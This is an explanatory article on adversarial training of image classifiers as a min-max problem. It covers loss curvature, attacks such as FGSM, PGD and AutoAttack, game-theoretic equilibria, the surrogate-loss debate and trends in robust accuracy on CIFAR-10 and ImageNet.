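# Adversarial training as a min-max problem, and whether it works by reducing the curvature of the loss

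## Adversarial examples, loss functions and curvature

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning classifiers resist small, deliberate changes to their inputs. An ordinary image classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy that looks the same to a person. Adversarial training searches around each training image for the slightly altered copy on which the model does worst, then trains the model on that copy. This is a min-max problem, meaning a maximisation nested inside a minimisation. It is less clear why the method works. One explanation, the curvature view, is that it works largely by making the model's loss closer to linear as a function of the image.

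### From logits to loss

A classifier takes an input x, here an image written as a long list of numbers, and computes one score per class. These scores are the logits z₁, z₂ and so on, and the model's answer is the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. Suppose the logits for cat, dog and frog are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is 0.41 if the image shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a frog. Training adjusts the parameters θ, the network's weights, to lower the average loss over the training data.

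The loss is related to whether the answer is correct, but it can change while the answer stays the same. Multiplying all three logits by ten leaves the answer as "cat" but lowers the loss on a cat image to about 0.00005. Someone who wants a wrong answer from the model usually tries to raise the loss rather than change the answer directly, because the loss changes smoothly with the input and the answer doesn't, and this mostly works.

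### What counts as a small change

Take an image x that the model classifies correctly. An adversarial example is a valid image x + δ that the model gets wrong, where the perturbation δ satisfies ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and it means nothing until someone picks a norm to measure δ with. Two are common. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single entry. (The ℓ in these names is a conventional label and has nothing to do with the loss ℓ(x).)

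Digital images usually store each colour value as an 8-bit whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers typically rescale to between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets each colour value change by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. Some papers leave the pixels unscaled and write the same budget as ε = 8. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) based its case for the ℓ∞ norm on the storage format. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. A budget of 8/255 is eight times larger, so it relies on the looser idea that people still see the same picture.

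Most of the experiments use one of three datasets. CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street) both have images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers per input. ImageNet has higher-resolution photographs in a thousand classes. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

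Budgets in different norms are hard to compare at a glance. If all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image change by 8/255, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, whereas the usual ℓ2 budget for these images is 0.5. Spread evenly, a budget of 0.5 allows a change of about 2.3/255 in each colour value, but an attacker could instead use it all to change one value by half its range. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, for a fixed change per pixel, the ℓ2 length grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so an ℓ2 budget is uninformative without the image size. They also acknowledge that finding a norm that faithfully matches human perception would be a research project of its own.

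### Slope and curvature

Fix the model and the label, and the loss becomes an ordinary function ℓ(x) of the input. Its gradient g lists the first derivatives, one per input number, and points in the direction of steepest increase. Its Hessian H is the square table of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from place to place. A function of two variables is enough to see both at work:

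f(a, b) = 3a + 4b + 3a² + 4ab + 3b²

At the origin the gradient is (3, 4), and the Hessian has rows (6, 4) and (4, 6). Moving to (0.1, 0.1) raises the function by 0.8. The gradient term contributes 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and the second-order term ½ δᵀHδ contributes the other 0.1. Doubling the step to (0.2, 0.2) doubles the gradient term to 1.4 but quadruples the second-order term to 0.4. So whether curvature matters depends on the budget as well as on the function.

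Curvature along a direction is how fast the gradient changes in that direction. For a direction v of length 1, it equals vᵀHv. The step from the origin to (0.1, 0.1) has length 0.141 and changes the gradient of f to (4, 5). This is a change of length 1.41, so the curvature is 10. Towards (0.1, −0.1) it is 2. In both cases the gradient changes exactly parallel to the step, so these directions are eigenvectors of H, and 10 and 2 are its eigenvalues. Every other direction has a curvature between these two values (along the a-axis it is 6). A negative eigenvalue would mean that the function bends downwards along that direction.

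For a CIFAR-10 image, H has about 9.4 million entries, but there is no need to compute them all. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) estimates the product of H with a vector by the same subtraction as above, taking the gradient at x and again a short distance away, then dividing the difference by the distance.

If the curvature stays close to zero everywhere within the budget, the loss is locally linear, meaning that its value and gradient at x are enough to predict it well throughout that region. Curvature is different from steepness. A ramp has no curvature however steep it is, and the lowest point of a narrow valley has high curvature but no slope.

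### The worst step when the loss is linear

If the loss is close to linear within the budget, the most damaging δ is easy to find. The problem is to maximise g·δ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and the maximum is ε times the dual norm of g, which depends only on g and the choice of norm.

Under an ℓ2 budget, the best δ points along g, and the loss rises by ε‖g‖₂. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each coordinate can change by up to ε independently of the others, so the best δ moves every coordinate by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The loss then rises by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g. With g = (3, 4) and ε = 0.1, the best ℓ2 step is (0.06, 0.08), which raises the loss by 0.5, and the best ℓ∞ step is (0.1, 0.1), which raises it by 0.7.

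The difference looks minor in two dimensions but is large in 3,072. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues stress that the contributions of the coordinates add up under an adversarial perturbation, whereas they mostly cancel under random noise. If every entry of g has size 0.01 and the budget is 8/255, the worst δ raises the loss by 0.96. A δ that moves each value by the same amount with a random sign typically shifts the loss by about 0.017, up or down, which is 55 times less.

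### Two landscapes

The loss depends on both the input x and the parameters θ, which gives two landscapes that are easy to confuse. An attacker keeps θ fixed and climbs the loss as a function of x, which has 3,072 dimensions for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Training descends the loss as a function of θ, usually in millions of dimensions, with the data fixed. Adversarial training does both, climbing in the first landscape to find δ and then descending in the second to update θ.

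The curvature view concerns the loss as a function of the input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues specify that their Hessian is with respect to the inputs, not the weights. The "flat" and "sharp" minima often discussed in neural network training belong to the loss as a function of the weights, and flatness in one landscape doesn't by itself imply flatness in the other. The two landscapes do have some similarities. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran attacks from many random starting points around the same image and reached many distinct local maxima of the loss with very similar values. They compare this to the folklore belief that the parameter landscape has many local minima of similar depth.

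### Attacks and robust accuracy

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, applies the ℓ∞ solution by computing g once and returning x + ε sign(g). Projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name performs gradient ascent on the loss, takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient at each, and projects the result back whenever it exceeds the budget.

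Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.0% robust accuracy at 8/255. Its top-ranked entry for that budget, a 2024 model trained with 300 million synthetic images, has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Most robust models lose more clean accuracy than the gap between these two suggests. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared leaderboard models with ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture and found that the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, both under ℓ∞ budgets.

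Any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, since a better attack might find adversarial examples that the first one missed. Attacks usually miss them because of gradient masking, which *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes as a gradient whose direction doesn't usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports a CIFAR-10 defence that kept 79.67% accuracy against a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss, but 40.22% when other kinds of attack were added. The network's logits were so large that the probability of the true class was almost exactly 1, and in finite-precision arithmetic nearly every entry of the gradient became zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD effective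 again without changing the model's predicted classes.

Strong curvature can mask gradients too. The defence in the 2024 evaluation had a "spiky" loss surface full of local optima, on which a plain gradient attack gets stuck. A model with a badly curved loss can therefore look more robust than it is, which makes it harder to relate curvature to robustness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of those completely and the seventh partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two that didn't.

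Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new model. Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, each with a different loss function. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An example counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. On 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them. It was still the standard tool in 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test, and an attack adapted to a particular model can lower the accuracy further. For example, the second-ranked model on RobustBench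 scores 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under a further attack adapted to its design.

### Too linear, or not linear enough

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because models are "too linear", contrary to early guesses that the cause was the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. If a linear unit computes w·x from n inputs, with weights of average size m, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε that matches the signs of w shifts the output by εmn. This shift grows with n even though no single input moves by more than ε. (Simon-Gabriel and colleagues later corrected the rate to √n, because typical weights shrink as n grows.) Modern networks are built from nearly linear parts because those are easy to train, and on this account they are vulnerable for the same reason. As evidence, Goodfellow and colleagues tested a logistic regression model, whose logit is exactly linear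 in the input, on telling handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%.

The curvature view appears to contradict Goodfellow's claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adversarial training makes the loss more linear around data points. They credit the robustness to that linearity and explicitly reject Goodfellow's diagnosis. Their figures also suggest that ordinary networks aren't very linear. At a budget of 4/255, an ordinarily trained 18-layer network kept 38.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against FGSM but only 0.2% against 20 steps of PGD. If the loss had been linear across the budget, FGSM would have found the worst δ and the extra steps would have gained nothing. Distinguishing slope from curvature resolves some of the disagreement. Goodfellow's linear unit fails because its many small slopes add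 up, and a linear function with a small enough gradient would be robust in any number of dimensions. Linearity alone therefore doesn't make a network robust. If adversarial training works by reducing curvature, either curvature caused most of the vulnerability in ordinary networks, or something else in the training must also keep the gradient small.

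## Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Since linearity alone doesn't make a network robust, it matters exactly what adversarial training optimises. Mądry and colleagues stated the objective in the form that most later work has adopted:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of ℓ(x + δ) ]

The term ℓ(x + δ) is the loss on the perturbed image, computed with parameters θ and the true label of x. The set S contains every perturbation the adversary may use, usually all those within the budget ε. The maximum over S is the adversarial loss of a single example, and E averages it over the data distribution (in practice, over the training images). The outer minimisation chooses the θ with the lowest average. If S contains only δ = 0, the problem reduces to ordinary training.

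Min-max problems are much older than neural networks. Mądry and colleagues trace them through robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that perform well in the worst case within a stated set, back to the statistician Abraham Wald. In the 1940s Wald proposed choosing the decision rule whose largest risk is smallest. For neural networks, the formula describes both attacks and defences. FGSM and PGD approximately solve the inner maximisation with θ fixed, and a defence is a way to solve the outer minimisation. The older practice of adding FGSM examples to the training data is the version that replaces the loss inside the maximum with a linear approximation.

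### What a small value guarantees

The maximum covers every δ in S, including those that no existing attack would find. A small adversarial loss therefore rules out any successful attack within S.

For cross-entropy, an image whose adversarial loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69, has no adversarial example within S. If the model's answer is wrong, some other class has at least as much probability as the true one, so the true class has probability at most ½ and the loss is at least ln 2. This also limits how many images can have adversarial examples when the average loss is small. If the objective is 0.07, at most about 10% of images can have one, because each of those images has a loss of at least 0.69.

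This guarantee has limits:

- It covers S and nothing else. A model that is safe at 8/255 may fail at 9/255, or when someone rotates the image by a few degrees, which changes many pixels by more than the budget.
- It holds for the data in the average. A low value on the training images doesn't ensure a low value on new ones.
- It needs the true maximum, and an attack that stops at some particular δ only gives a lower bound on that.

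The adversarial loss that networks reach in practice can also be large. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 classified 46% of test images correctly under a PGD attack. Each of the other 54% had a loss of at least 0.69 under that attack, so the average adversarial loss was at least 0.37.

### Who moves first

The maximum is inside the expectation, so the adversary, who knows θ, chooses a separate δ for each image. If the maximum were outside the expectation, the adversary would have to use the same δ for every image, which is a much weaker attack.

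Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower sees it and replies. Here the defender leads by choosing θ. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) makes this point about adversarial training specifically, and argues against analysing it with concepts from games in which both players move at the same time.

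The name "saddle point problem", which Mądry and colleagues use for their objective, is loose for the same reason. A saddle point is a pair (θ*, δ*) where θ* is the best choice against δ* and δ* is the best choice against θ*. In a zero-sum game, where one player's loss is the other's gain, this is a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning that neither player randomises. The min-max problem only requires θ* to be the best choice given that the adversary will reply to it. The two notions agree if the loss is convex in θ and concave in δ (and the players choose from suitable sets), because the order of play then makes no difference, but a neural network's loss generally has neither property.

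A simple game shows the difference between the min-max and max-min values. The defender chooses θ and the adversary chooses δ, both between −1 and 1, and the loss is (θ − δ)². If the defender moves first, the adversary picks whichever endpoint is further from θ, and the loss is (1 + |θ|)². The defender's best choice is θ = 0, so the min-max value is 1. If the adversary moves first, the defender copies δ and the loss is 0, so the max-min value is 0. No pair of fixed numbers is an equilibrium, because the defender would move to δ and the adversary would then move away.

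An equilibrium appears once the adversary can randomise. Suppose it plays −1 and 1 with probability ½ each. The expected loss is

½(θ + 1)² + ½(θ − 1)² = θ² + 1

which is lowest at θ = 0. Against θ = 0 the loss is δ², so −1 and 1 are both best replies. Neither player can gain by switching, and the value is 1, the same as when the defender moves first. The defender has no need to randomise because the loss is convex in θ.

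A min-max solution exists much more often than a pure equilibrium. Jin and colleagues show that any continuous loss has a min-max solution if both players choose from closed and bounded sets, although finding it is NP-hard in general. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (Gao, Liu and Yu, 2022) proves that a solution exists for neural networks of a fixed width and depth. So adversarial training has a well-defined target even if the game has no equilibrium.

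### Equilibria and randomised classifiers

Equilibria still matter for the practical questions of whether a defender should randomise and whether a procedure that alternates between the two players converges.

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) studied a two-class game in which the payoff is the error rate and neither player randomises. If the two classes are overlapping bell curves, this game has a trivial equilibrium in which the adversary pushes every point towards the boundary by the full budget and the best boundary stays where it was. They first excluded this equilibrium by penalising the adversary slightly for each point it moves, or for the distance it moves the point. The adversary then moves only points that it can push across the boundary.

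Under such a penalty, each player's best reply gives the other a reason to change strategy. Suppose the classes are cats and dogs. The adversary moves every cat near the boundary to the dog side, leaving a strip on the cat side with no cats in it. The defender's best reply is to relabel that strip as "dog", which creates a new boundary to attack. Pinot and colleagues prove that no pure equilibrium exists under either kind of penalty, so an attack designed without knowledge of the classifier is strictly weaker than the best attack tailored to it.

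They also conclude that no deterministic classifier can be optimally robust. This seems too strong as a statement about the min-max objective. The number game above also has no pure equilibrium, but θ = 0 still has the lowest worst-case loss of any θ.

Pinot and colleagues also study a mixture of two classifiers, in which the second is the best response to the best attack on the first. The mixture picks one of the two at random for each input, and an attack that works on one tends to fail on the other. They prove that, with suitable probabilities, the mixture has a strictly lower worst-case risk (including the adversary's penalty) than the first classifier alone. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their mixture kept 55% accuracy against a version of PGD adapted to mixtures, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. Clean accuracy fell from 83% to 80%.

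Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, dropped the penalty and let both players randomise. Their motivating example has three points on a line. Class A always sits at 0, class B sits at −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the two classes are equally common. The adversary can move any point by up to 1. One classifier answers "B" only to the left of −½, and another only to the right of ½. Each has an error rate of ¼ without an attack and 1 with one. If the defender flips a coin between them, the adversary must guess which way to move the class A points and is right half the time, so the error rate under attack falls to ¾. If the adversary also flips a coin, neither player can improve, so this is a mixed equilibrium.

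The example covers only a choice between those two classifiers. A classifier that always outputs "A" would have an error rate of ½ under any attack, which is lower than the mixture's.

Meunier and colleagues prove that, for any bounded loss that satisfies a mild continuity condition, the order of play doesn't matter if both players can randomise, and approximate equilibria always exist. An adversary who already knows the classifier gains nothing by randomising. They also prove that a deterministic defender does as well as a randomising one if the loss is convex in θ, as in the number game. The loss of a neural network isn't convex in θ, so randomising might help the defender.

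How much it helps in practice is unclear. In Meunier and colleagues' experiments, mixtures of adversarially trained networks gained a little over one percentage point on CIFAR-10, but took about four times as long to train with two networks and twelve times as long with four. The 13-point gain in the earlier experiment needs some caution, because mixtures are hard to attack. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) calls an attack consistent if, for any input that every member classifies correctly, it finds a perturbation that lowers the mixture's accuracy whenever one exists. An ordinary gradient attack on the average of the members isn't guaranteed to do this, so the 55% is an upper bound. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proves that a mixture's adversarial risk never exceeds that of its worst member. Averaging the members'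 outputs doesn't have this property, and the paper constructs two linear classifiers whose average is less robust than either. Randomness at test time may also be avoidable. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) turns a robust randomised classifier into a deterministic one by drawing the random choices in advance and taking a majority vote.

In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) studied whether alternating play converges. They used a linear classifier with the hinge loss, which penalises answers that are wrong or only narrowly right. Each feature has mean μ in one class and −μ in the other. A feature is non-robust if |μ| ≤ ε, because the adversary can then shift its mean to zero or beyond. In each round, the adversary responds optimally to the current weights, and the defender then finds the optimal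 weights for the resulting data.

If a non-robust feature has a positive weight, the adversary shifts it far enough that it points to the wrong class. The defender responds with a negative weight, the adversary shifts the feature the other way, and so on. Balcan and colleagues prove that with enough of these features the weights never converge. A pure equilibrium still exists. In it, the adversary shifts each non-robust feature by exactly μ, so that its mean is zero in both classes. The feature then carries no useful signal, and the defender gives it zero weight. Every equilibrium has the same classifier. This result is compatible with that of Pinot and colleagues because here the adversary isn't penalized for shifts that don't increase the loss.

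A linear classifier also has a formula for the worst δ, so Balcan and colleagues could substitute it into the loss and minimise over the weights directly. They compared this with alternating play on synthetic data with one robust feature that was right 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak non-robust ones. Direct minimisation gave 70% accuracy both with and without an attack, while alternating play gave 100% without an attack and 0% with one.

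A further experiment, on telling handwritten 0s from 1s, suggests that the trouble comes from the order of play, so it need not extend to adversarial training, even though that also alternates. When the defender took only one gradient step per round, the two procedures reached similar robust accuracy. With two steps per round the alternating version lost about 10 points, and with three almost 20. Training to the optimum against a fixed δ treats the adversary as if it had moved first. Taking one small step and then recomputing δ keeps the adversary moving second, which is much closer to how people train deep networks. The proofs don't extend to that setting, though. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) points out that theoretical work on equilibria in adversarial training had covered only toy models and static players.

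### The surrogate-loss objection

In the min-max objective, both players use the same loss with opposite signs. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this is a mistake when the loss is cross-entropy. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The real goal is a low worst-case error rate, where the error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one.
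2. The error changes only in jumps, so training uses a smooth surrogate that is never below it. (Cross-entropy qualifies after division by ln 2.)
3. For the defender, who minimises, an upper bound is the right kind of surrogate, since pushing it down far enough forces the error down too.
4. For the adversary, who maximises, it is the wrong kind. The surrogate can rise while the error stays at 0, so the δ with the highest loss may leave the answer correct even if some other δ in S would make it wrong.
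5. A defender who trains on such δ is not training on the worst case, and has no guarantee that the worst-case error will fall.

Robey and colleagues illustrate the fourth step with two possible outputs of a ten-class classifier. One perturbation gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. The classifier is correct, and its cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.11 = 2.21. Another perturbation gives the true class 0.49 and one other class 0.51, so the classifier is wrong, but its loss is only 0.71. An adversary who maximises cross-entropy picks the first perturbation and misses the adversarial example.

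These two outputs are hypothetical, but Robey and colleagues also construct a three-class linear classifier where the failure occurs. Its logits at (a, b) are −b, −a and a. The true class is the first, and the adversary can move the point (0, −1) by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.8. Within that distance, cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where the loss is 0.97 and the logits are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the answer is still correct. At (0.57, −0.43), the loss is only 0.92, but the logits are 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the answer is wrong.

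The number of classes determines which cross-entropy losses could come from either a correct or a wrong answer. A wrong answer has a loss of at least ln 2, while a correct answer among K classes can have a loss of nearly ln K, which is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand. Only losses between these two values are ambiguous. With two classes there is no such range, and maximising cross-entropy is the same as looking for the most damaging change to the answer.

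### Separate objectives for the two players

The proposed fix is to give the adversary a different objective. For each wrong class j, Robey and colleagues define the negative margin as the logit of class j minus the logit of the true class. The answer is wrong when one of these margins is positive. The new problem is:

- The defender minimises the average of ℓ(x + δ*) over θ, with ℓ still the cross-entropy.
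- The adversary chooses δ* in S, and a wrong class j, to make the negative margin as large as possible.

The players' objectives now differ, so the game is no longer zero-sum, but the adversary still moves second. If any perturbation in S produces an adversarial example, the δ* that maximises the margin does too. This holds for any classifier, but only if the maximisation is exact. A deep network's margin, like its cross-entropy, is not concave in δ, so a gradient method can still miss the maximum.

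Their algorithm, BETA (for "best targeted attack"), runs a separate gradient ascent for each wrong class, or nine per image on CIFAR-10, and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. Robey and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 and tested them with 40 steps of PGD and with APGD, the self-tuning PGD used in AutoAttack. For each network, they report results for the checkpoint that did best on held-out data and for the last checkpoint of the run. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

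| Training attack | Clean, best | PGD, best | PGD, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71 | 45.91 | 39.45 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37 | 45.22 | 45.00 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11 | 49.20 | 48.70 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

PGD and BETA training differ most clearly at the last checkpoint. Networks trained with PGD suffer from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls. Training with BETA almost eliminates the fall. For the PGD-trained network, the fall is 6.5 points when measured with PGD but only 1.7 with APGD. Oddly, its last checkpoint was more accurate under APGD than under PGD, although APGD should be the stronger attack. Robey and colleagues take BETA's effect as evidence that the wrong surrogate causes robust overfitting. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*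 instead attributes the overfitting to the network memorising non-robust features after the learning rate drops.

BETA can also test trained models. On nine of the leading RobustBench models of the time, its accuracy estimates were within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's, and it ran about five times faster. But a targeted version of APGD with the same number of steps did at least as well on all nine.

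### The case for keeping cross-entropy

If the maximisation is exact, the highest cross-entropy within S, divided by ln 2, is an upper bound on the worst-case error, and an adversarial loss below 0.69 rules out adversarial examples. Robey and colleagues' claim that the standard surrogate "voids all guarantees" on robustness therefore isn't quite right. The cross-entropy at BETA's δ* also gives an upper bound, which is tighter because it can't exceed the maximum. The looseness of the standard bound matters most for networks whose adversarial losses fall in the ambiguous range, and more for attacks than for training, since an attack has to produce a wrong answer.

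The measured benefit for training is also small if one stops at the best checkpoint. With ten steps each, PGD and BETA training differ by 0.04 points in accuracy under APGD, although the BETA network has 1.7 points more clean accuracy. Anyone who already uses early stopping would have to run nine ascents instead of one for little extra robustness.

There is some theoretical support for using a margin loss. Gao and colleagues prove that if both players use one, the min-max solution has the highest adversarial accuracy of any network with the same structure. It is less settled whether a convex surrogate can reliably replace the error under attack. Robey and colleagues cite papers that disagree about this even for linear classifiers.

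The curvature view starts from a Taylor expansion of ℓ, so it explains changes in the adversarial cross-entropy loss, which is only loosely related to the error rate. If lower curvature cut the highest loss around an image from 2.2 to 0.8 in a ten-class problem, the image could have an adversarial example both before and after the change, or have none either time.

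## How the two nested problems are solved in practice

The standard method, from Mądry and colleagues, solves the inner maximisation with PGD and the outer minimisation with gradient descent, using cross-entropy loss in both. Robey and colleagues later objected to using cross-entropy as a surrogate loss.

### One training step

A single step goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
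2. For each image x, pick a random starting perturbation δ₀ within the budget.
3. Repeat k times: δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + α sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x + δₜ)) )
4. Update the parameters once: θ ← θ − η · (batch average of ∇_θ ℓ(x + δₖ))

Here α is the attack's step size, η is the learning rate, and Π is the projection back into the budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget, Π clips each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. Implementations usually also clip the pixels of x + δ so that it remains a valid image.

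For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used k = 7 steps of size α = 2/255, with a budget of 8/255. Suppose the perturbation of one colour value starts at 3/255 and the gradient there stays positive. It moves to 5/255, then 7/255, then 8/255, where the projection holds it. If it starts at −8/255, seven steps take it only to 6/255. Because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, each step moves every entry by α however small its derivative is, which Mądry and colleagues say makes the step size easier to choose. They run the attack only once per image in each batch, because the image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

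The third part takes most of the computation. Each gradient takes a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the derivatives. Ordinary training needs one pair of passes per batch, and adversarial training needs k + 1. With k = 7, adversarial training takes eight times as much computation, or slightly less, since the attack doesn't need derivatives with respect to the weights. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, cite a case where adversarial training took ten times as long as ordinary training.

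The obvious way to reduce computation is to lower k. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) used two steps of APGD, which reduces the computation to three pairs of passes. Huang and colleagues used one step, but stored each image's perturbation and started from it in the next epoch. Single-step training needs care because the model can suddenly lose its robustness to multi-step attacks.

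### How well PGD solves the inner problem

Finding the true maximum is NP-hard in general because a network's loss isn't concave in δ. Mądry and colleagues argue that PGD is good enough because the local maxima it reaches have very similar losses. They took five test images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits) and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each. For each image, the final losses had no outliers on either ordinary or adversarially trained networks, although they were much lower on the adversarially trained ones.

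Two maxima were typically about as far apart as two random points within the perturbation budget, and the angle between their perturbations was close to 90°. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

These patterns also show that the loss isn't linear within the budget. If it were, every run would climb towards the same corner, x + ε sign(g). Widely separated maxima mean that the gradient changes a good deal within the budget, and the dip means that the loss curves upwards along the line between them. Mądry and colleagues also found adversarial perturbations that point against the gradient at the original image. If the loss were linear, these perturbations would lower it. But they describe these patterns for their networks as a group, so we can't tell from them how much adversarial training changes the curvature.

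Mądry and colleagues conjecture from the clustering that no attack that relies only on gradients will find much higher maxima than PGD does, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. They accept that there might be isolated higher maxima that gradient methods rarely find. Clustering can't rule this out, because runs that all miss the same high point would cluster too. Gradient masking can cause such misses in practice.

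More steps and restarts can still strengthen the attack, even when the losses cluster tightly. On MNIST, their network had 93.2% accuracy against one run of 40 steps, 91.8% against one run of 100 steps and 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps. Part of the reason may be that 40 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4, while the allowed range is 0.6 wide (0.3 in each direction). A small difference in loss can also decide whether the network's answer changes, and only one of the attacker's runs has to succeed.

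### Robust accuracy from 2017 to 2026

The 2017 MNIST network kept over 89% accuracy at ε = 0.3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. With ordinary training, the same network had 99.2% accuracy on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM. The adversarially trained network used a shortcut that MNIST allows. It relied on only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of the three set every pixel below some threshold to zero. This removes small changes to dark pixels, which make up most of a typical MNIST image. Mądry and colleagues tried building such tricks in by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD attacks on the resulting networks succeeded on every test image. The adversarially trained network's robustness fell sharply soon after the test budget passed 0.3.

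CIFAR-10 was harder. The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, of two networks that differ in width by a factor of ten.

| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, ordinary | 92.7 | 27.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Narrow, PGD | 79.4 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 43.7 |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

The often-quoted 46% comes from the wide network's 45.8%. Even after adversarial training, 20 steps of PGD lowered this network's accuracy by 10 points more than FGSM did, so its loss still wasn't linear out to 8/255.

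Widening the network raised clean accuracy more than robust accuracy here, but a network can be too small for adversarial training to work. On MNIST, very small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training could make them accurate. Larger networks reached lower values of the min-max objective.

The best accuracies under attack have risen a lot since 2017. In Bunzel's 2026 survey of RobustBench, the highest accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (93.6% clean) and 62.12% on ImageNet at 4/255 (78.80% clean). The CIFAR-10 model scores lower under an adapted attack. Both models date from 2024, as do the newest entries on the leaderboard, so better models may exist elsewhere. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% on CIFAR-10 under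 AutoAttack, with a higher clean accuracy of 95.76%.

Much of the improvement seems to come from data and computing power, and the training loop has changed little. Wu and colleagues take ten attack steps per image and use TRADES, a 2019 variant of the objective that adds the clean loss to a penalty on how far the network's output can move within the budget. One of their smaller networks had 56.85% accuracy against 40 steps of PGD when trained on the real CIFAR-10 images alone, and 73.77% when trained with nine synthetic images for every real one. In a separate comparison under AutoAttack, a larger network and five times as much training raised accuracy from 71.31% to 74.97%.

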